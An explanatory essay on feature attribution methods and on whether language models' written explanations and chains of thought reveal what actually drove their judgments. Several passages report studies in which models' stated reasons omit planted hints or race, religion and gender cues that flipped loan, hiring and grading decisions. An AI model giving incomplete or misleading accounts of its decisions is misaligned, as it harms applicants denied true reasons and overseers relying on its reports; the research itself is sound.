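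Chen and colleagues tested independent and conditional SHAP values, each on a task that suits it. They trained a model to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value, and set the features to their averages one by one in that order. The predicted risk fell much further with the independent ranking. This is almost true by definition, because in a linear model a feature's independent SHAP value is exactly the change that comes from setting the feature to its average. They also simulated patients' responses to a drug, which depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and tried to recover those 40 from a trained model. The conditional ranking found more of them, because it gave credit to informative genes that the model had dropped in favour of correlated ones.

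The independent version also has a weakness. It pairs this essay's length with the argument quality of any other essay, including combinations that rarely occur. This is harmless with a linear formula, but a neural network may behave strangely on inputs unlike anything in its training data, and the attribution would then partly reflect that behaviour.

### Integrated gradients: the route from a baseline

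A gradient measures how much a model's score changes when one feature changes slightly, and it can be zero even for a feature that affected the score. Suppose a scorer awards one point for the first page of an essay and nothing for further pages. A two-page essay earns that point for its length, but the gradient for length is zero because adding or removing a little text doesn't change the score.

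Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, solved this by adding up gradients along a path. One chooses a baseline input, such as a black image or an average essay, and moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input. The credit for feature i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where F is the model, x is the real input, x′ is the baseline, and xᵢ and x′ᵢ are the values of feature i in each. The number α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input, and ∂F/∂xᵢ is the gradient for feature i. The integral is the average gradient along the way. For the two-page essay and a blank baseline, the gradient is 1 for half of the path and 0 for the rest, so length gets 2 × 0.5 = 1 point.

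The essay scorer's gradients are 0.9 for length and 0.1 for argument everywhere. With an average essay as the baseline, length therefore gets 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 and argument gets 1 × 0.1 = 0.1, as in the independent SHAP calculation. If the baseline is instead an essay that is just as long but badly argued, with L = 2 and A = −2, length gets nothing and argument gets 3 × 0.1 = 0.3, which is the entire difference between the two scores. Both results are correct, but a vendor that wanted to hide the scorer's reliance on length could choose the second baseline and report that argument accounted for the whole difference.

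Even with the same baseline, integrated gradients and SHAP can differ. Suppose a scorer marks grammar and content separately and awards the lower mark. An essay gets 1 for grammar and 3 for content, and the baseline is 0 for both. Integrated gradients gives grammar all the credit, because grammar is the lower mark all along the path from the baseline to the essay's marks. SHAP gives each half a point, because the score would be 0 if either mark were 0. Sundararajan and colleagues use the same mathematical example and call the choice between the answers somewhat subjective. The first answer would be more useful to a student who wants a higher score, since only better grammar would raise it.

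### When an attribution is no better than a guess

People often read an attribution as advice. If length earned 1.8 points, it seems to follow that a longer essay would earn more. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this inference can be worthless for a large class of methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients. The class consists of methods that are both "complete" and "linear":

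- **Complete** means that the credits add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline.
- **Linear** means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, then each feature gets the credit it would get if its own function were the whole model.

An example with only one feature shows the problem with these two properties, though both sound desirable. One essay scorer awards 0.9 points per unit of length L. Another awards 1.8 points per unit up to L = 1.5, then subtracts 1.8 points for every unit beyond that. Both give 0 to an essay of average length and 1.8 to an essay with L = 2. Any complete method that uses the average essay as its baseline must therefore credit length with 1.8 in both cases, even though the student should write more to raise the first score and less to raise the second.

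Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such pairs exist very generally. For any attribution and any behaviour of the model near the input, some model has both. This is possible because the attribution depends partly on what the model does at the baseline, which may be far from the input. A flexible model can do almost anything far from the input without changing how it responds to small changes to this essay, which are what the student is asking about.

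The theorem treats this as a hypothesis test in which someone sees only an attribution and must decide whether the score would rise or fall with a little more of a feature. The test's sensitivity is how reliably it recognises a falling score, and its specificity is how reliably it recognises a rising one. Flipping a coin gives 50% on each, and always answering "fall" gives 100% and 0%, so both ways of guessing total 100%. No rule based on a complete and linear attribution can guarantee a higher total. The same limit applies to distinguishing any two behaviours, including whether the model responds to a feature at all, so a credit of zero doesn't show that a feature had no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that drew that conclusion about eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero.

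The proof requires that the baseline include values of the feature outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, and that the model come from a class that contains piecewise linear functions with a few pieces. Neural networks of moderate size meet the second condition.

A guarantee covers the worst case, so attributions could still be useful for the models that developers train. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and compared how the model responded with what the attributions suggested. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME, neither of which is both complete and linear, sometimes did much better on tables. On images, no method did much better than guessing.

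### Asking the model again

The researchers checked the attributions by rerunning the model, and anyone who can query the model can do the same without calculating an attribution. Suppose someone wants to know whether a score responds to a feature within a distance δ of its current value. They can try n random values in that range and report a response if the output ever changes. If the model ignores the feature, this test never raises a false alarm. If the model responds by at least ε, the test detects it with probability

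1 − (1 − 2ε/(Mδ))ⁿ

where M is the steepest slope the model can have. The limit on slope matters because, without one, the response could be a spike too narrow to hit. With M = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries already detect a response 92% of the time.

Testing takes far more queries when features act together. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that checking ten features jointly with over 90% sensitivity takes roughly 20,000 queries under the same settings. Testing the ten one at a time would take about fifty, but it would miss a response that appears only when several features change at once. These figures assume that the tester knows a limit on the model's slope, which an outsider usually won't.

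The theorem doesn't show that SHAP values are miscalculated, since 1.8 is the correct share of the difference from an average essay. It also doesn't apply if one knows enough about the model to rule out the awkward cases. For example, if a lender builds its model so that a higher income never lowers the score, the direction of that effect is known without an attribution. Limiting only the slope isn't enough, as Bilodeau and colleagues note that their result still holds under that limit. If the model is linear, every one of these methods recovers its behaviour exactly.

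### Earlier warnings

Researchers had doubts about attribution well before the theorem. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested methods that highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a model. They replaced an image classifier's learned weights with random numbers in 17 stages and redrew the highlights after each one. The highlights should change greatly if they depend on what the model learned. Guided backpropagation and guided GradCAM produced essentially the same highlights throughout, while those from plain gradients and ordinary GradCAM changed as they should.

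With integrated gradients, the outline of the bird in the photo remained visible after several stages, although the positive and negative credits almost immediately lost all correlation with the original ones. The outline remained because the method multiplies gradients by the input. Someone judging the picture by eye could easily have mistaken it for an explanation. Adebayo and colleagues point out that an edge detector, which uses no model, produces similar pictures.

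The later paper *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the images used. On tasks designed so that only one object in the image determined the label, guided backpropagation also passed. A single failure is therefore weaker evidence against a method than it first appeared. Passing is also weak evidence that a method works, because an explanation can change with the model and still be wrong.

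In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used feature attribution methods at work, and 21 of them had often seen two methods disagree about the same prediction. One recalled a loan refusal in which bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

The researchers then ran six methods on models for four datasets. For a model that sorted news sentences by topic, they compared the eleven words each method ranked highest. Most pairs of methods gave the same rank to the same word for fewer than 10% of those words. LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed much more closely on images, with a rank correlation of 0.90. In 86% of responses to a survey that presented conflicting explanations, data scientists either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know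 how to choose.

But two methods can disagree and both be right. Consider the essay of average length with an outstanding argument (L = 0, A = 2). Its gradients are 0.9 for length and 0.1 for argument, so a gradient method ranks length first. Independent SHAP gives length 0 and argument 0.2, so it ranks argument first. The gradients correctly measure how much the score would change if each feature changed, while SHAP correctly measures how much each feature moved this essay's score from the average. Krishna and colleagues found a pattern that fits this explanation. On the tabular data, plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered inputs, and integrated gradients agreed strongly with gradients multiplied by the input. Agreement between those two groups was poor.

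Still, a data scientist who doesn't know what each method measures can't tell a harmless disagreement from an error, and the survey suggests that many don't know.

### Words, passages and language models

An LLM judge has no short list of features, so researchers usually attribute its output to pieces of the text it reads. The simplest method removes one word and measures the effect. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, define a word's influence as

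I(w) = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x without w)

where x is the text, ŷ is the model's answer and p is the probability the model gives that answer. To remove a word, they replace it with a "redacted" marker. On 1,000 short texts that a model had classified as positive or negative, removing the most influential word reversed the answer only 34% of the time for a smaller model and 30% for a larger one. The answer evidently often depends on more than one word, and a list of single words can miss how they work together. Sun gives the example of fact-checking, where what matters may be that a name in the claim matches the same name in the evidence.

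Other work attributes answers to whole passages, such as search results or documents given to the model. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes two ways to test such attributions. One is to remove the top-ranked passages and check whether the original answer becomes much less likely. The other is to check whether the attribution scores predict the effect of removing different combinations of passages.

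Rerunning the model without each passage in turn takes a lot of compute when the input is long. Faster methods exist, but according to *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026), they have no guarantee of accuracy and can fail when passages interact. The paper presents an algorithm that estimates the effect of removing each passage to within a chosen error. The number of evaluations it needs depends on that error and not on the number of passages. The experiments used Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model by current standards.

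Even perfect estimates of this kind can mislead. Suppose an LLM judge reads a CV and a reference letter that both mention that the applicant managed a team, and the judge would reject the applicant without any management experience. An auditor who removes one document at a time would find that neither mattered, because the remaining one still contains the fact. Removing both would reveal the effect, and SHAP, which considers every combination, would split the credit equally between them.

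Removing text can also create inputs that the model never learned to handle, such as sentences full of gaps. To account for this, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) counts an attribution as faithful only if it predicts the effects of changes to the input within a stated tolerance and the model's training prepared it for inputs changed in that way. Most language models would fail the second condition for redacted text unless their developers had trained them on it.

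Attribution methods can also assign credit to features inside a model, not only to words. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied SHAP and integrated gradients to 116 features inside a language model and compared each feature's credit with the effect of changing that feature directly. The size of the credit correlated with the size of the effect at only about 0.26 to 0.28, and the sign of the credit had no significant relationship with the direction of the effect. A disclosure based on these credits could therefore list a factor as helping someone when it had counted against them.

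A faithful attribution may also differ from the reasons an expert would give. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, trained a model to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation, and used two methods to extract the passages behind each prediction. The passages did well on tests of faithfulness, which check whether the model makes the same prediction from the passages alone and whether its confidence falls when they are removed. But they differed substantially from the reasons that legal experts gave. One of the methods tries several attribution techniques on each case and keeps the passages whose removal changes the prediction most, which partly explains a good score on the removal test. The expert comparison also covered only ten cases. If the passages are faithful, however, the mismatch shows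 that the model relies on different parts of the text than the experts do, and a method that chose passages closer to the experts' reasons would have hidden this.

### What attribution is good for

Attribution works very well for simple models. Anyone with the essay scorer's formula can recompute the credits of 1.8 and 0.1. Many practical scoring models are hardly more complicated. The loan model that Chen and colleagues tested, for example, was a logistic regression, which is linear in the log odds of default. Ensembles of decision trees are harder. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) adapted SHAP to them because an earlier method could reduce a feature's credit after a change that gave the feature more impact. But a tree ensemble's score can rise and then fall as a feature increases, so even with a correct SHAP value, applicants can't always tell whether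 raising or lowering the feature would help.

For complicated models, the user has to settle the question before choosing a method. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) concludes that every method relies on assumptions and proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting them. The checklist includes what the input was compared with and what it means for a feature to be absent. Reporting such assumptions would also improve disclosures. For example, "Length accounted for 95% of your score" is ambiguous, but a student can understand and an auditor can check the statement "Compared with an essay of average length and average argument, yours gained 1.8 points for its length and 0.1 for its argument."

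The two approaches also work well together. A developer with thousands of features can't test every combination by hand, but can use attributions to pick out a few dozen suspicious features, as Ribeiro and colleagues did with the newsgroup headers. The developer can then change each one and rerun the model. The attributions only have to be good enough to suggest where to look, because the rerun supplies the evidence. This method will still miss any feature that gets little credit but has a large effect, so a search that finds no suspicious features doesn't rule them out.

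## Do language models' explanations name what drove their judgments?

A language model that screens applications or grades essays can also write out its reasons, either after the verdict, when someone asks for an explanation, or before it, in reasoning text called a chain of thought. Either text is much easier to read than a list of attributions, and an employer could copy it into a notice. To find out whether the stated reasons are the real ones, researchers run counterfactual tests and check whether the text mentions what they changed.

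### Hints that change the answer

The first tests of this kind planted a hint in a multiple-choice question. Turpin, Michael and colleagues showed in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) that a hint could change a model's answer without appearing in its chain of thought. Chen, Benton and colleagues found the same in models trained to reason at length, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, repeated the test in three steps:

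1. The model answers a question without any hint.
2. The researchers pick one of the other options at random and add a hint that points to it. One version says that a Stanford professor thinks this is the answer. Another puts the answer in the question's metadata, and a third marks it with black squares, after examples in which black squares marked the right option.
3. If the model switches to the hinted option, a second language model reads the chain of thought and records whether it mentions the hint.

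In tests of three small models on three sets of questions, when a model switched its answer after being given a hint, its chain of thought omitted the hint at least 80% of the time.

The rate at which models acknowledge hints varies widely between experiments. *Lie to Me* (2026) found that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 74.8% of the time, while Chen, Benton and colleagues had reported 39%. The newer study used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the model may have changed in between. In *Unspoken Hints* (2025), models solving mathematics problems usually acknowledged a correct hint written as an equation, at rates above 80%. When the hint was just the plain answer, they often acknowledged it less than 10% of the time, even though it made them more accurate. A figure like 39% therefore applies to one model with one kind of hint, and is little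 guide to how often the model would acknowledge other influences.

### Names on a résumé

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked language models to decide whom to interview. They used real résumés and changed only the signs of race and gender, such as names. With a short prompt and an instruction not to discriminate, the models treated the groups almost equally. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black over white candidates and women over men.

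Claude Sonnet 4 reversed its decision on 63 résumés when only the demographic signal changed. Its reasoning did not mention race or gender in any of those cases.

Karvonen and Marks had to decide in advance which factors to test. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search. They looked for "unverbalized biases", meaning factors that shift a model's decisions but that the model cites as a reason in at most 30% of the cases where its decision flips. "Bias" here means only a systematic shift, whether or not it is unfair. The method works like this:

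1. One language model reads 30 applications and suggests factors that might sway a decision, such as gender or a formal tone.
2. Another model writes two versions of each application, one that strengthens the factor and one that removes it. A third discards a factor if its two versions also differ in other ways.
3. The model under test decides on both versions and writes out its reasoning.
4. The researchers count the flips in each direction, and a language model checks whether the reasoning cites the factor.

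To decide whether a factor has an effect, they use McNemar's test, which ignores all the pairs where the two decisions agree. Suppose a lender's model sees 2,500 pairs. In 220 pairs it approves only the first version, and in 130 it approves only the second. The first version therefore gets 90 more approvals, or 3.6 percentage points. If the factor had no effect, each flip would be equally likely to go either way. The test measures how far the split is from even:

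(220 − 130)² / (220 + 130) = 23.1

Chance alone would produce a value this high less than twice in a million tries.

Testing many factors creates another problem, because at the usual 5% threshold one irrelevant factor in twenty would pass by luck. The researchers therefore use a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of factors tested. With 100 factors, each one has to pass at 0.05%.

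### What the models left out, and what they cited

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and two sizes of Gemma 3. The models screened 1,336 résumés, 2,500 synthetic loan applications and 1,500 synthetic university applications. The researchers found 52 unverbalized biases, which changed acceptance rates by 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points. Every gender effect favoured women, and every effect of race or ethnicity favoured the minority group. The researchers suggest that safety training may have overcorrected for discrimination, but they have no direct evidence of this. Some models also favoured formal writing or fluent English in loan applications, and QwQ-32B favoured job applicants who spoke Spanish.

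Religion affected Claude Sonnet 4's loan decisions. It approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the pairs where its decision flipped. In two applications that differed only by a sentence about religious affiliation, the model treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one and acceptable in the other.

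Ethnicity had a larger effect on the same model. A 55-year-old janitor in Ohio reported an income of $156,564. When the application called him Caucasian, the model found this income implausible for a janitor, raised the possibility of fraud and refused the loan. When it called him African American, the model praised his "strong income level" and approved it. (A single pair like this could be a coincidence, since models don't always decide the same way twice. The evidence is the pattern over 1,490 pairs.)

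However, the models cited most of the factors that affected them. Of the 99 factors that had a statistically significant effect on QwQ-32B's loan decisions, the model cited 96 often enough to pass the 30% threshold. The table compares some factors that models cited with some that they left out.

| Factor and task | Effect on acceptance, in percentage points | How often the reasoning cited it |
|---|---|---|
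| Good English, hiring | 21.5 | 79% |
| Living near the job, hiring | 20.0 | 100% |
| Willingness to learn, hiring | 18.0 | 100% |
| Minority ethnicity, loans | 6.0 | 1.7% |
| Formal tone, loans | 4.4 | 2.4% |
| Being female, university admissions | 4.3 | 10.9% |
| Minority religion, loans | 3.7 | 12.4% |

The 96 out of 99 figure slightly overstates how well the models did. A model could pass the threshold for a factor without mentioning it in more than half of the decisions the factor flipped. The checker also sometimes counts a passing mention as a reason, and it agreed with human annotators on 84% of a sample. But most factors are not close to the threshold. Of the factors that flipped any decisions, 56% were cited in more than half of the decisions they flipped.

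Grok 4.1 Fast's explanations were much more open than the other models'. They cited race in 67.5% of ordinary university applications, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1, and one inferred from an applicant's first name that she would add "diversity value". But an open explanation isn't always accurate. In loan decisions, Grok sometimes noted an applicant's background and added that it was irrelevant. The checker counts this as citing the factor, and would do so even if the denial were false.

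Arcuschin and colleagues cite a study by Chua and Evans in which models trained to reason at length acknowledged planted hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for ordinary models. Arcuschin and colleagues found no such advantage for natural factors. QwQ-32B cited 97.0% of the factors that significantly affected its loan decisions, and an ordinary model built from the same base cited 97.2%.

### Can an explanation help someone predict the model?

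Looking for omissions can only show where explanations fail. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured what explanations get right. They reason that an explanation that reveals a model's criteria should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They also argue that tests based on planted hints will become less useful as models improve, because better models don't follow the hints.

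In their test, a model judges a case and explains its answer. For example, it might predict whether a patient has heart disease. A second model, the predictor, then has to guess how the first will judge a similar patient, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. The measure is called normalised simulatability gain:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

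If explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 0.75 to 0.82, the gain is 0.07 / 0.25 = 0.28, which means they remove 28% of the errors the predictor would otherwise make. A gain of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative gain means the explanations lower the predictor's accuracy.

Mayne and colleagues used 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets covering medical diagnosis, income, employees leaving their jobs, bank marketing and moral dilemmas about traffic accidents. The two cases in a pair differed in at most two features. Most came from real records, which avoids the strange inputs that editing text can create. Five predictors guessed the answers of 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Explanations helped the predictors for all 18 models, with gains of 11.0% to 36.5%.

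One objection is that any sensible explanation might help predict a model's answers. A doctor's account of the risk factors for heart disease would probably improve guesses about a model's diagnoses, even if the doctor had never seen the model. To test this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer.

| Model family | Gain from the model's own explanation | Gain from another model's explanation |
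|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |

A model's own explanation was consistently better than an outsider's, and Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some private knowledge of how they decide. But an outsider's explanation still produced between 88% and 95% of the gain, so most of the useful content seems to be what any competent model would write about such a case.

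Explanations also sometimes misled the predictors. For about 6% to 15% of pairs, depending on the model, all five predictors guessed wrongly after reading the explanation. The smallest models did worst. But GPT-5.2 also gave a misleading explanation when it had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, on the principle of "not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved, so that principle alone can't explain its first choice.

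The benefit depends on the task. Averaged over the models, the gain was 42.8% for diabetes but only 6.0% for the moral dilemmas. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found that explanations helped human participants as well as models, although how much depended on how the researchers constructed the second case. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which looked at mistakes and odd behaviour on open-ended prompts, two models' ordinary explanations did not help predictors. Loan and job applications are closer to the structured cases in Mayne and colleagues' datasets, so explanations are probably more useful there than in open conversation.

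### How both results can hold

Arcuschin and colleagues found that models' explanations omit some factors that influence their judgments, while Mayne and colleagues found that explanations reveal how models decide. These findings are compatible because a factor can matter to an applicant and still have almost no effect on a predictor's accuracy.

Suppose a lender's model decides mainly on debt and credit history, but also favours minority religions by 3.7 percentage points. Its explanations mention debt and credit history but not religion, and they raise a predictor's accuracy from 0.75 to 0.82. One test pair in ten differs in religion. If the explanations mentioned religion, the predictor could get perhaps another 3.7% of those pairs right, which is 0.37% of all pairs. Accuracy would rise to 0.8237 and the gain would go from 28% to about 29.5%, so someone who looked only at the gain would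 hardly notice the omission.

So explanations seem to convey a model's main criteria and leave out small or awkward ones. The evidence that size matters is fairly good. Models cited good English in hiring, where it had a large effect, but not in loan decisions, where its effect was only 2 to 5 points. Whether awkwardness itself makes models omit a factor is less clear. The low gain on moral dilemmas suggests that it does, as does the failure to mention race in Karvonen and Marks's 63 flipped decisions. But in Mayne and colleagues' study of income predictions, explanations misled most often when a person's education or occupation changed. Changes in race, sex or age made no difference to how often they misled.

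A small factor can still decide the outcome for an applicant close to the cut-off. If a lender copied the model's explanations into its refusal notices, most notices might describe the model's criteria fairly well. But applicants whose religion or ethnicity had decided the outcome would get notices that left out that reason, and they would have the best grounds for a complaint.

### What LLM judges write about their verdicts

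The same gap appears when language models grade texts. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, six LLM judges each chose the better of two answers and gave a short reason. The researchers attached invented labels to the answers, such as a date of 1950 or 2025, and swapped them. For five of the judges, the table's preference columns show how many percentage points more often the judge chose an answer when it carried the newer date.

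| Judge | Preference for 2025, factual answers | Reasons that mention the date | Preference for 2025, stories | Reasons that mention the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0% | 16 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 0% | 9 | 1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 | 0% | 14 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 | 46% | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 32 | 57% | 29 | 5% |

The sixth judge, Claude 3 Haiku, preferred newer stories by 71 points and never mentioned the date. Judges also preferred answers with a "human" label to those with an "LLM" label, and no judge mentioned this kind of label in more than 2% of its reasons.

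Gemma and Qwen acknowledged the date fairly often when they judged factual answers but hardly ever when they judged stories, possibly because an old date is a respectable reason to distrust a factual answer but a poor reason to dislike a story. If so, whether a judge's explanations are truthful for one kind of text is weak evidence of whether they are truthful for another. All six judges are old by current standards, and newer ones may be less easily swayed.

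A judge can also change its stated reasons without changing its verdict. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had five small open-weight models compare summaries of the same document. In most experiments, one language model had paraphrased both summaries, so neither was better. The researchers labelled one summary as written by an LLM and the other as written by older software. When the labels did not change the verdict, about 43% of Mistral's explanations still used language that fitted them. For three of the other judges, the figure was 10% or less.

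In another experiment, Tapwal and colleagues padded one summary with redundant text to see whether judges would reward the extra length and call it "detail". Between 30% and 55% of the explanations used language matching the padding. A student reading such an explanation would learn that detail matters, but could not tell from it that padding works just as well.

Asking the judges to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding made this worse, with 48% to 70% of explanations matching the padding. A stricter procedure cut the share to between 15% and 26%. In it, the judge first quotes evidence for each criterion, then scores the summaries using only those quotations, and only then picks a winner. When judges saw false labels and then the true ones, they changed their verdicts 76% to 85% of the time with an ordinary prompt, but 5% to 22% of the time with the stricter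 procedure. The 76% to 85% range is probably higher than it would be for summaries of different quality, since a judge has little reason to stick to a choice between two paraphrases. The paper gives no confidence intervals.

### Is an incomplete explanation unfaithful?

Researchers disagree about what these omissions mean. Zaman and Srivastava argue that an explanation compresses a complicated computation into a few sentences, so it has to leave things out. A chain of thought that omits a hint may therefore be incomplete without being unfaithful.

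They support this with other tests on the same chains of thought. In one, they replaced the whole text with three dots and asked for the answer again. If the answer changes, the text must have contributed to it. The answer changed for more than 20% of the supposedly unfaithful chains in many settings, and for up to 60% in one. In another test, they trained the model to forget a single step of its reasoning and checked whether its answer changed. For one of the three models, at least half of the chains they could test contained a step that changed the answer when forgotten.

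They also asked the models the same question many times. If n responses follow the hint and c of them mention it, the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen responses mentions it is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. Suppose 4 out of 32 responses mention the hint. One response then has a 12.5% chance of mentioning it, but a set of eight has a 70% chance. For hints from the Stanford professor, one model reached almost 90% with sixteen responses, while the other two stayed below 50%. For hints in metadata or black squares, extra responses hardly helped. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that a lot of the apparent unfaithfulness comes from brevity.

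That is a reasonable defence of chains of thought as a research tool, since a developer can easily generate sixteen. But an applicant gets only one explanation, so the 12.5% is the relevant figure. US credit law also wouldn't excuse the omission as incompleteness, because Regulation B requires a lender to disclose every principal reason.

The tests with dots and forgotten steps show that the text helped to produce the answer, but such text can still omit what led the model to write it. Zaman and Srivastava found that some of a hint's influence passes through chains of thought that never mention it. The janitor's loan may be an example. The model's negative assessment of his income could well have led to the refusal, so a notice that cited it would be accurate, but incomplete, because the model made no such assessment when the application gave a different ethnicity.

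### Are the tests themselves reliable?

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that the usual tests of faithfulness are poorly suited to language models. The same model can give different answers and different explanations when run twice on the same input. It may also react to changes that seem trivial to people, such as a missing comma. If a researcher deletes the words an explanation names, the model may still guess the answer from what it already knows.

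The last point counts against the explanations more than against the tests. Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge that an answer staying the same without the named words can be a sign of false attribution.

Random variation is a more serious problem, even for a careful study like that of Arcuschin and colleagues. In the invented example with 2,500 loan pairs, 220 flips followed the general trend and 130 went against it. If all 130 were random, about 130 of the 220 were probably random too, and the factor produced only the remaining 90. A perfectly faithful model would cite the factor in those 90 cases, which are 26% of the 350 flips, so under the 30% rule it would count as failing to disclose the factor.

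Some of the findings hold despite this objection. For ethnicity in Claude Sonnet 4's loan decisions, the published effect and significance level imply roughly 120 flips in one direction and 30 in the other. Ethnicity must then account for around 90 of the 150, or 60%, but the model cited it in only 1.7%. A similar calculation suggests that religion produced at least a quarter of the flips, about twice the share in which the model cited it. Researchers could settle such cases by running each version many times. Mayne and colleagues did this for two of their models to see how far inconsistency limits prediction. An observer who knew each model's most common answer to every question could reach a gain of at most 78% for one and 91% for the other. The models' actual explanations achieved a gain of about 35% for both, so randomness accounts for only part of the shortfall.

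Asking for an explanation can also change the decision. In Karvonen and Marks's experiments with a description of Meta's culture in the prompt, three leading models showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models reasoned first, but came back when the prompt also limited selection to the top 10% of candidates. If an employer screened applicants with yes-or-no answers and later reran the rejected applications with reasoning to get explanations, those explanations would describe a different decision process from the one that rejected the applicants.

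Most of these studies use a language model to read the explanations, because there are too many for people to check. This works tolerably well for a narrow question, such as whether a text cites religion, but much less well for the broader question of whether an explanation is complete. In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) deleted some of the middle steps from 450 correct solutions to mathematics problems, then had three LLM judges rate how complete the reasoning was from 0 to 4. With 70% of the middle steps missing, the average rating was still around 3. A regulator that used such a judge to check lenders' explanations for missing reasons would probably approve many that it should reject.

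## Can a judge know its own weights, and can training improve the report?

A reported weight is easier to check than a written explanation, whose gaps are hard to find because nobody has a complete list of what it should contain. If a judge reports that income counts twice as much as references, a researcher can estimate both weights from the judge's decisions and compare their ratio with the reported one. Psychologists developed this method to study people, and their results are also a useful benchmark for models, since people made most of these judgments first.

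### How well do people know their own weights?

In *Telling more than we can know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people are largely unaware of the factors behind their choices and that their explanations are mostly inferences made afterwards (summarised in Morris, Carlson and colleagues, *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, 2025). On this view, a woman who explains why she rented a flat is drawing on general ideas about what people look for in flats, and a stranger could have given the same explanation. The claim became very influential, although clinical psychologists continued to assume that patients can learn what drives their decisions.

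To test the claim, one needs an estimate of the real weights. Suppose someone chooses many times between two homes, a and b, that differ in size, kitchen quality, traffic and so on. Logistic regression, a standard way to estimate the weights, assumes that the probability of choosing a is

P(a) = 1 / (1 + e^(−D)), with D = Σ wᵢ × (aᵢ − bᵢ)

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the two homes' values on attribute i. The regression finds the weights wᵢ that make the person's actual choices most likely. Because the researcher invents the homes, size and kitchen quality don't have to go together the way length and argument do in real essays, so their weights are much easier to separate. The person then reports how much each attribute mattered, and the researcher correlates the reported weights with the estimated ones.

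Researchers in the 1970s and 1980s assumed that everyone adds up all the attributes like this. But people often take shortcuts, such as considering only the most important attribute, so those studies probably misjudged how much people knew. Morris and colleagues fitted both the full weighted sum and several shortcuts to each person's choices, and found that only 40% of people used the full sum.

In three studies, people in the US made 100 choices between homes to rent or between films, with nine attributes per option, and then reported their weights and their method. The correlation between a person's reported and estimated weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. Between 35% and 47% of participants described their method entirely correctly, compared with about 17% expected from guessing. Around half of the people choosing homes used only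 one attribute, which is easy to report. Without them, the averages for homes were still 0.75 and 0.82.

These results surprised specialists. The researchers described the homes task to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44, and only three guessed as high as 0.80.

People could have worked out their weights by remembering what they chose, without special access to their own thinking. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observer for accurate guesses about that person's weights. The observers' correlations were lower by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, which puts their averages at about 0.63 and 0.32. So people seem to know something about their weights that observers couldn't infer from their choices.

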